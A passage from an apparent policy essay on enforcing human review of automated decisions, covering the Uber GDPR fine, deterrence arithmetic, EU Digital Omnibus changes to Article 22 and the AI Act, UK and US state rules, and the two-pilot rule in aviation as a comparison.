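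The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out temporary suspensions. The AP has not published how many drivers it thinks Uber affected. If the figure is right, it supports Uber's argument that the harm was limited, but it also means that one employee, spending two hours per driver, could have reviewed all 126 cases in less than two months. The courts have to decide whether anyone did.

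Uber may never pay the full amount. It is still contesting the AP's fines of 10 million euros from 2023 and 290 million from 2024, which arose from the same French complaint. PPC Land cites an analysis of 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines, which found that close to 40 percent of the total had been annulled by courts or was still being challenged by companies. Many of those challenges may fail, so this share is not the chance of winning an appeal.

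### What the delay does to deterrence

The fine came six years after the complaint and eight years after the first violations. A company that can earn 8 percent a year on its money could cover a fine of 825 million euros in 2026 by setting aside about 520 million in 2020. Any appeal that postpones payment reduces the cost further.

Delay did not lower the limit on Uber's fine, however, because the company grew so quickly. The GDPR limits the fine for breaking Article 22 to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the AP used Uber's turnover for 2025. Uber's revenue in 2018 was about 11.3 billion dollars, so a fine the following year could not have exceeded roughly 400 million euros. A company with shrinking sales would gain from delay through both the interest and a lower limit.

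Delay does more damage to the idea of a common floor. A rival that paid people to review its drivers' accounts from 2018 to 2022 had higher costs. If it lost customers or left a city as a result, a fine on Uber in 2026 doesn't undo that. The duty protects such a rival only if managers at firms like Uber believe at the time that a fine will eventually outweigh the savings, and they may expect to have moved to another company by then.

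Late investigators also find less evidence. If a regulator asks in the third year how long reviewers spent on each file, a firm that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months will no longer have them. It is easier to prove years later that a firm had no reviewers at all, since a firm that had employed them could normally produce contracts and payslips. Regulators who want to punish token review should therefore require firms to keep review records for as long as an investigation may take.

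The drivers receive no share of the fine either. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action for compensation. Compensation would add to the deterrent, though it would come even later.

### Recruitment in 2027

In 2027, European authorities will check many employers' use of automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI tools. The EDPB chooses a topic each year for participating national authorities to examine together, and it chose this one in November 2026, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a vendor's article. CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* also names AI recruitment as the topic.

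The authorities can select employers without waiting for complaints, which addresses a weakness that the New York audit exposed. Recruitment is a good choice for this approach because rejected applicants rarely know how the employer decided.

However, joint action reaches only a small share of employers. In 2024 authorities examined how organisations handled requests for access to personal data, and 1,185 organisations responded. The EU has more than 50,000 companies with at least 250 employees. If the recruitment action is the same size and covers only large companies, it will reach about one in 40 of them.

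Whether authorities detect token review depends partly on what they ask. An employer asked whether people review its rejections can truthfully say yes if a recruiter clicks "approve" on every one. If the authorities instead ask for the number of rejections and the hours recruiters spent on them, an employer with one part-time overseer for thousands of rejections would have to report figures that work out to a few seconds each.

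Authorities may also become more likely to fine violations. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines under which authorities should generally not fine minor infringements but should strongly presume that others warrant a fine, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### How large a penalty courts will enforce

Business customers may be able to enforce human oversight through their contracts. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a provider that sells expert work produced with AI and promises that competent people review it. A client who receives a good report cannot tell whether anyone would have caught a bad one. But a provider with competent staff can afford to promise a large payment if its work fails, while one with token reviewers would lose money on such a promise.

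The payment that a contract promises for a bad report has to exceed the client's loss, because the client can't always prove that the provider failed. If a bad report costs the client 100,000 euros and the client can prove the failure half the time, the contract must promise 200,000 euros to compensate the client on average. In general, the payment must equal the loss divided by the chance of proof. Failures are harder to prove when the provider's checking software uses the same underlying model as the software that wrote the report, because the two tend to make the same mistakes.

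Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. American courts generally allow only compensation for the loss. In England, since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a court strikes down a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that an English judge would accept human oversight as a legitimate interest only if penalty clauses helped clients distinguish competent providers from pretenders. But they can do that only if clients expect courts to enforce them at a high enough multiple.

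The model therefore has two stable outcomes. With the values Bauer chose for England, if clients expect courts to enforce payments of more than 1.77 times the loss, the expectation grows until it settles at four times the loss. If they expect less, it shrinks until courts enforce only compensation, and clients can no longer learn anything about a provider's staff from its promises.

Insurance can change the outcome, because a promise is also worthless if the provider can't pay. Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In one simulation, the most providers can pay falls to 1.5 times the loss. If insurance returns after one period, the expected multiple recovers. After three periods, it has fallen below 1.77, and it continues down to 1 even when insurance returns.

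These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not predict court rulings. Bauer chose them to fit legal sources and an earlier model instead of estimating them from contracts, and he knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as a legitimate interest. He also runs a compliance firm, which may benefit if companies worry about proving their oversight. The model suggests the damage would be limited, because lawyers can often word an obligation so that the rule on penalties does not apply.

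The multiple is calculated like the fine in the worked example, but with the client's loss replacing the lender's gain and the chance of proof replacing the chance of detection. If English courts enforced four times the loss, a client would have to prove at least one failure in four. At the 5 percent detection rate that the worked example assumed for token review, the multiple would have to be 20, far above anything in Bauer's calibration for England. A refused borrower has no such contract with the lender, so she depends on regulators and her legal rights.

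### Fines and detection rates in practice

In the worked example, a lender gained 3 a year from open automation and 2 from token review, and faced a fine of 20. If these figures are in millions of euros, the fine is the GDPR maximum for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) calls the Uber fine a notable exception to their usual restraint. That fine was about 46 percent of the maximum, and the same share of the lender's maximum would be €9.2 million.

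| Fine for one year's violation | Chance of a fine needed to deter open automation | Chance of a fine needed to deter token review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million euros, paid at once | 15% | 10% |
| 9.2 million euros, paid at once | 33% | 22% |
| 9.2 million euros, paid six years later | 52% | 34% |

The last row assumes that the lender earns 8 percent a year on the money until it pays.

Actual detection rates appear to be far lower. The New York department checked very few companies, and among those it found one of at least 17 potential violations, or about 6 percent. Its inspectors mostly had to look for documents on websites, which is much easier than finding out whether someone read a file. In the Netherlands, the AP imposed fines in 0.03 percent of its cases between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land. Many of those cases were presumably minor, so a serious offender is more likely than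 that to be fined.

A large fine can make up for a low detection rate only when review is cheap relative to turnover, as it probably was for Uber's permanent deactivations. Lenders' savings from skipping review, by contrast, grow with the number of people they refuse. The online lender with 400 refusals a day would save about 900,000 euros a year by dismissing its 18 officers, if each costs 50,000 euros a year. A fine of 20 million euros would deter it if the chance of being fined in a given year exceeded 4.5 percent, and a fine of 9.2 million would do so if the chance exceeded about 10 percent.

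A lender that refuses 40,000 applications a day would save 90 million euros a year by dismissing the 1,800 officers who review the refusals. If its turnover were 1 billion euros, the maximum GDPR fine would be 40 million euros, less than half of one year's savings. Even being fined the maximum every year would not deter it. The authority would have to order the lender to stop refusing applications without human review, which the GDPR allows, and then check that the new reviewers were actually reviewing refusals.

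Regulators could improve enforcement most cheaply by having every large lender and employer report each year how many refusals its reviewers signed and how many hours it paid them to do it. The number of refusals per hour would reveal firms whose reviewers signed as fast as Cigna's, without a complaint or an inspection. A firm could lie, but regulators could check its figures against payroll records and the accounts of former reviewers.

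## Whether the duties survive competition between countries

If one country made its lenders report their reviewers' hours and punished those that signed loan refusals without reading them, human review would become more expensive only there. The lenders would point to foreign rivals that let software decide, and a finance minister who wanted investment might side with them. Scholars of regulation have made two opposite predictions about what happens next.

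The first is a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules to attract business. The standard example is American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever its customers and offices are, and it pays that state a fee. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had attracted so many large companies by writing rules that suited their managers.

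The second prediction comes from Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School, who in 2012 named it the Brussels effect. She argued that a strict rule in one large market can spread without any treaty, because global firms adopt it everywhere. The market has to be large, and its authorities have to be capable and choose strict rules. The rules have to apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, and firms have to find it cheaper to follow one standard worldwide than to vary it by country.

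Requiring human review of credit and similar decisions meets the condition about consumers, because the GDPR binds firms anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A lender that moved its headquarters to Singapore would still have to follow Article 22 unless it gave up its European borrowers. This leaves little room for a race like Delaware's, in which governments loosen their rules to attract companies.

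The last condition mostly fails, because companies can usually limit human review to the countries that require it. Suppose an online lender refuses 400 Europeans and 400 Americans a day. Having officers review the European refusals costs it about 900,000 euros a year, and reviewing the American ones too would double the bill. The lender's software already records each applicant's country, so it can send only the European files to officers. A manufacturer that sells one model of a device worldwide can't adapt it to each country as cheaply.

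Some of the AI Act's duties spread more easily to other countries. A company that sells recruitment software has to build in a way for European customers to override it, and will probably leave that function in the version it sells in Texas. But the duty to appoint a trained overseer falls on the employer, and the Act doesn't impose it on a Texan employer, so a recruiter in Texas may have the override function but not the time or authority to use it.

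Other governments have also copied the European rule, often without requiring a human reviewer. Brazil's data protection law of 2018 followed the GDPR closely and let people request a review of solely automated decisions. In 2019 the Brazilian Congress voted to require that a person carry out the review. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement, saying it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and affect the supply of credit. Brazilian firms can therefore argue that software may carry out the review. China's law of 2021 lets people refuse significant decisions that a firm makes only by automated means, and South Korea added a similar right in 2023.

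### Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus

The European Union has meanwhile come close to loosening its own rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, citing "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness", according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The package followed reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta (European Law Blog, *A Tempting Shortcut*, 2026). So Article 22 came under pressure because of concern about competitiveness, as in the first prediction, although no lender had threatened to leave.

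The Commission proposed replacing a person's right under Article 22 not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule that a firm may take one "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. This alone would have changed little, because the CJEU already treated Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The larger change was to the exception for contracts, which a firm could use "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

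That phrase would have removed the main obstacle for lenders, which is the authorities' view that automation is not necessary when a less intrusive method, such as having an officer read the file, would work as well. The Commission's explanatory text asked firms to compare only automated methods and choose the less intrusive of those that were equally effective, so lenders would not have had to consider using an officer instead. A lender would still have had to show some need for the automated decision and offer human review on request. But it could probably have dismissed almost all of its 18 officers without asking any applicant for consent.

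The proposal then went to the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and to the European Parliament. The EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, issued a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. Ten days later, Cyprus, which chaired the Council until the end of June, circulated its first redraft of the GDPR changes, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

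Published accounts of what the governments did to Article 22 seem to contradict each other, mainly because they describe different drafts. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote about the February text. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the changes to the structure of Article 22 among those that governments seemed to have removed, and *The Digital Omnibus*, also by EDRi, describes the proposal to weaken the Article as "no longer present". Barczentewicz (2026), writing in June about the text of 21 May, reported in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council had kept a broader rewrite but returned to the old wording of a "right not to be subject".

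The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, presents a new version of Article 22 that several governments had demanded. The new version keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, and moves the point about contracts into a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. According to the note, Cyprus took the regulators' joint opinion into account when preparing the second draft, on the advice of several governments.

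The May draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contains the full wording. It merges the first two paragraphs of the current Article, restores the person's right, and repeats the duties to offer human intervention and to protect sensitive data. Under its recital 38, a firm relying on a contract does not have to show that only software could have taken the decision. The Commission therefore lost its change to the Article, but the recital keeps much of its argument about contracts.

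A lender's lawyer would quote that recital in court. Recitals help judges interpret an article, but the CJEU has long held that they can't justify departing from it. The May draft also requires the automated processing to be necessary for the contract, whereas the present Article requires the decision to be necessary. A judge could conclude that the lender must justify the use of software itself, which the recital seems to make easier. Until the CJEU settled the conflict, only cautious lenders would keep their officers, and the common minimum standard would be applied unevenly even within the EU.

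Barczentewicz, whose institute had supported the reform, complains that the Council left too much to the EDPB, including the job of specifying criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. That part of his complaint is weaker than the rest, because the GDPR has given the EDPB that job since 2018. He is more persuasive on enforcement in general, since regulators who read exceptions narrowly can also read a new recital narrowly. The law's effect therefore depends on regulators as much as on its wording.

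The governments' ambassadors received a draft negotiating mandate on 22 June, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The governments did not agree on a position until 21 October, under Ireland's chairmanship, as the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the mandate's changes to the GDPR, and none concern automated decisions. That suggests Article 22, which covers those decisions, was no longer a major dispute, though the summary may have left out a small but important change.

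Governments conceded more on the data that companies use to build AI. The Commission had proposed a clause confirming that AI developers may rely on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data without consent. According to European Law Blog, Cyprus kept the clause in February and reduced it to a recital in May, and Ireland put it back into the binding text in September. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the result a "digital expropriation" and claims that such processing would automatically be lawful. This overstates the change, since firms would still formally have to show that the processing is necessary and that people's rights do not outweigh it. But the clause's return shows that a compromise can be reversed within months.

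Parliament has not yet agreed its position, and talks with the Council begin only after it does, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party leads the work for the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats leads it for the civil liberties committee. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that their joint June draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), citing noyb, says most centre-right members favour looser digital rules, the centre-left defends the present ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the package. A majority for weakening Article 22 is possible but not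 obvious.

So far, Article 22 has survived a direct attempt to loosen it in the name of competitiveness. But most lenders can satisfy it with a consent box and a part-time reviewer, which costs little, so industry has little reason to lobby for its removal. If authorities began to enforce genuine review of every refusal, the pressure to loosen it would grow.

### The postponed duties of the AI Act

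The AI Act fared worse, even though its oversight duties are cheaper to comply with. These were due to apply to the eight high-risk areas from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. A second proposal in the same package, which moved much faster than the first, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk areas and 2 August 2028 for products. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council adopted the law on 29 June, five weeks before the first deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

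Supporters of the delay mainly argued that companies were about to face duties whose technical standards were not finished. The standard on human oversight was still an early draft. The Spanish bank BBVA, which uses the kind of systems the Act covers, welcomed the principle that the duties should not apply before their implementing rules were final. Critics of the delay included the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026), which urged legislators not to slow down the regulation of AI, especially of high-risk systems.

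Providers can hardly build for a standard nobody has written, which is a good practical reason to delay their duties. It does not explain why legislators delayed employers' duties to the same date, since a company can appoint and train an overseer without any standard.

The Commission wanted the duties to take effect only once standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this conditional delay in favour of fixed dates, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates protect the common floor better, because under a conditional delay, firms that help write the standards would gain from writing them slowly. If the oversight standard is late again, the duties will apply without it unless legislators move the date a second time.

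The possibility of delay also discourages early compliance. An employer that hired a part-time overseer at 12,500 euros a year to meet the August 2026 deadline will have spent almost 17,000 euros by December 2027 on a duty that did not yet apply, while a rival that ignored the deadline saved the money. The sum is small, but a provider that redesigned its software early may have lost far more, and managers who remember this will wait longer to prepare for the next deadline.

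### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. In 2021 a government taskforce led by the Conservative politician Iain Duncan Smith recommended abolishing Article 22, which Britain had kept after leaving the EU. Most respondents to a public consultation opposed abolition, and the government dropped the idea. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead replaced the Article with four new ones, in force since 5 February 2026.

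Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it, and a firm assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. With some exceptions, Article 22B still prohibits significant solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion. For decisions that use other data, a firm no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent, and can usually rely on its own legitimate interests, as it can for ordinary processing.

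In return, Article 22C requires the firm to tell people about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are significant, so a future government could make the test much stricter or much looser without a new Act.

The online lender with 400 refusals a day shows how the versions differ.

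| Rule | May software refuse applicants alone? | Reviewers the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the authorities read it | Only under an exception, and the lender's ability to employ officers counts against it | 18 officers, or valid consent from applicants and a part-time reviewer |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Only under an exception, but the lender's ability to employ officers no longer counts | Probably a part-time reviewer |
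| Council's draft, May 2026 | As now, with the Commission's point about contracts in a recital | Between the two, until the CJEU rules |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, unless the decision uses sensitive data | A part-time reviewer |

The United Kingdom has in effect moved from a prohibition back to something close to the right to object in its Data Protection Act 1998. A British applicant who asks for a review may do as well as before, but British lenders no longer have any legal reason to check refusals that nobody contests. British regulators may also be more sympathetic to cost arguments than European ones, since the ICO now has a statutory duty to weigh innovation and competition alongside privacy.

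The EU had a strong means of resisting. Personal data moves freely from the EU to Britain only because the Commission has found that British law protects it adequately, and many British firms depend on that finding. The Commission renewed it for six years in December 2025, although the British Parliament had already passed the new Articles. Bygrave predicted in 2000 that the EU would probably not insist on this principle abroad, and his prediction has held for 26 years. A British lender that serves French customers still has to follow Article 22 for them, so it can run two procedures, as the American lender would.

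### California, Colorado and Washington

American states compete with one another more directly than countries do, because a company can move jobs between states without dealing with visas or customs. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had this competition in mind in April 2025, when he warned the state's privacy regulator that its draft rules on automated decisions could endanger California's lead in technology. The regulator narrowed the rules, and the version that applies from January 2027 lets employers and lenders avoid the rules' duties by having a competent person with real authority review the decisions. In October 2025 Newsom also vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He thought the bill was too broad.

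In September 2026 California adopted a law against dismissals that AI decides alone, which a simple race to the bottom would not have produced. Dismissals suit such a rule because they are rare and expensive to get wrong. A company with 50,000 American employees, a tenth of them in California, that dismisses 2 percent of its staff a year would have about 100 Californian cases. If a manager paid 50 dollars an hour spent an hour on each, the reviews would cost 5,000 dollars. Reviewing all 1,000 dismissals would cost another 45,000 dollars, which may be less than the cost of maintaining two procedures and explaining in court why employees in Texas get the worse one. Bradford's mechanism, in which companies apply the strictest rule everywhere, could therefore work for dismissals, but it would not work for millions of loan refusals.

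Colorado passed a broader law, then narrowed it before it took effect. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered high-risk systems in lending, employment, housing and other fields, and let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite concerns about its effect on the industry and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027 and keeps a qualified right to human review. Companies had argued throughout that the Act would drive investment to other states.

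The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order, which singled out Colorado's Act for criticism, could not repeal it, since only Congress or the courts can override a state law. But it gave Colorado's legislators another reason to back down.

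Companies reasonably object to following fifty different sets of rules. A single federal duty of human review would solve that problem and, by setting a common minimum, keep states from undercutting one another. A federal law that cancelled the state duties without replacing them would also solve it, but would leave no minimum standard. The Trump administration's measures so far have taken this second approach.

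### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airlines face stronger international competition than most lenders, and automation already does much of the flying. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save the industry more than 35 billion dollars a year. Yet airliners almost everywhere still carry at least two pilots. American rules require this on airline flights, and European rules require it on commercial jets.

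Aircraft makers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study, published in 2025, found that with present cockpits nobody could sufficiently show that this would be as safe as having two pilots awake. The lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, and nobody would be checking her actions. The other pilot, if woken in an emergency, would need time before she could think clearly. EASA decided to study better cockpit technology before going any further.

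The burden of proof was decisive. Aircraft makers had to show that a smaller crew was safe, whereas nobody asks a lender to show that its software refuses people as fairly as its officers did. The crew rule also rests on worldwide standards. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if they meet minimum international standards, which require at least the crew for which the aircraft is certified. If one country certified a single-pilot airliner on easier terms, others could keep it out of their airspace, and an airline that can't land in Frankfurt or New York gains little from a lenient regulator at home. No treaty lets France reject a loan decision because the lender's home country has lax rules, though the GDPR partly makes up for this by applying to foreign lenders that offer loans to people in the EU.

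Licensing also helps the duties survive. Pilots would lose jobs if crews shrank, so their unions watch for exemptions and campaign against them worldwide, much as doctors did in Utah. Pilots also have a better claim to impartiality than most professions, because they are on board if smaller crews turn out to be a mistake.

Compliance is also easy to see, because the cabin crew, ground staff and pilots all know when a pilot's seat is empty. But a second pilot can be present without being alert. In January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air flight in Indonesia were asleep at the same time for 28 minutes. An outsider can learn little about pilots' attention by counting them, or about credit officers' attention by counting signatures. However, instructors regularly test pilots in simulators, where they introduce engine failures and faulty instruments and watch how the pilots respond. Lenders could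 test their credit officers in a similar way, but no law requires it.

Minimum-crew rules for airliners have not permanently blocked automation either. Many airliners once needed a flight engineer as a third crew member. When manufacturers designed cockpits that two people could manage, American pilots' unions objected, and a presidential task force examined the evidence. It concluded in 1981 that two were enough, and flight engineers gradually disappeared. Regulators lowered the minimum openly, based on evidence, and for every airline that flew the new aircraft. Britain also openly lowered its minimum for human review in 2026, but without first measuring how many wrong refusals its reviewers had been catching.
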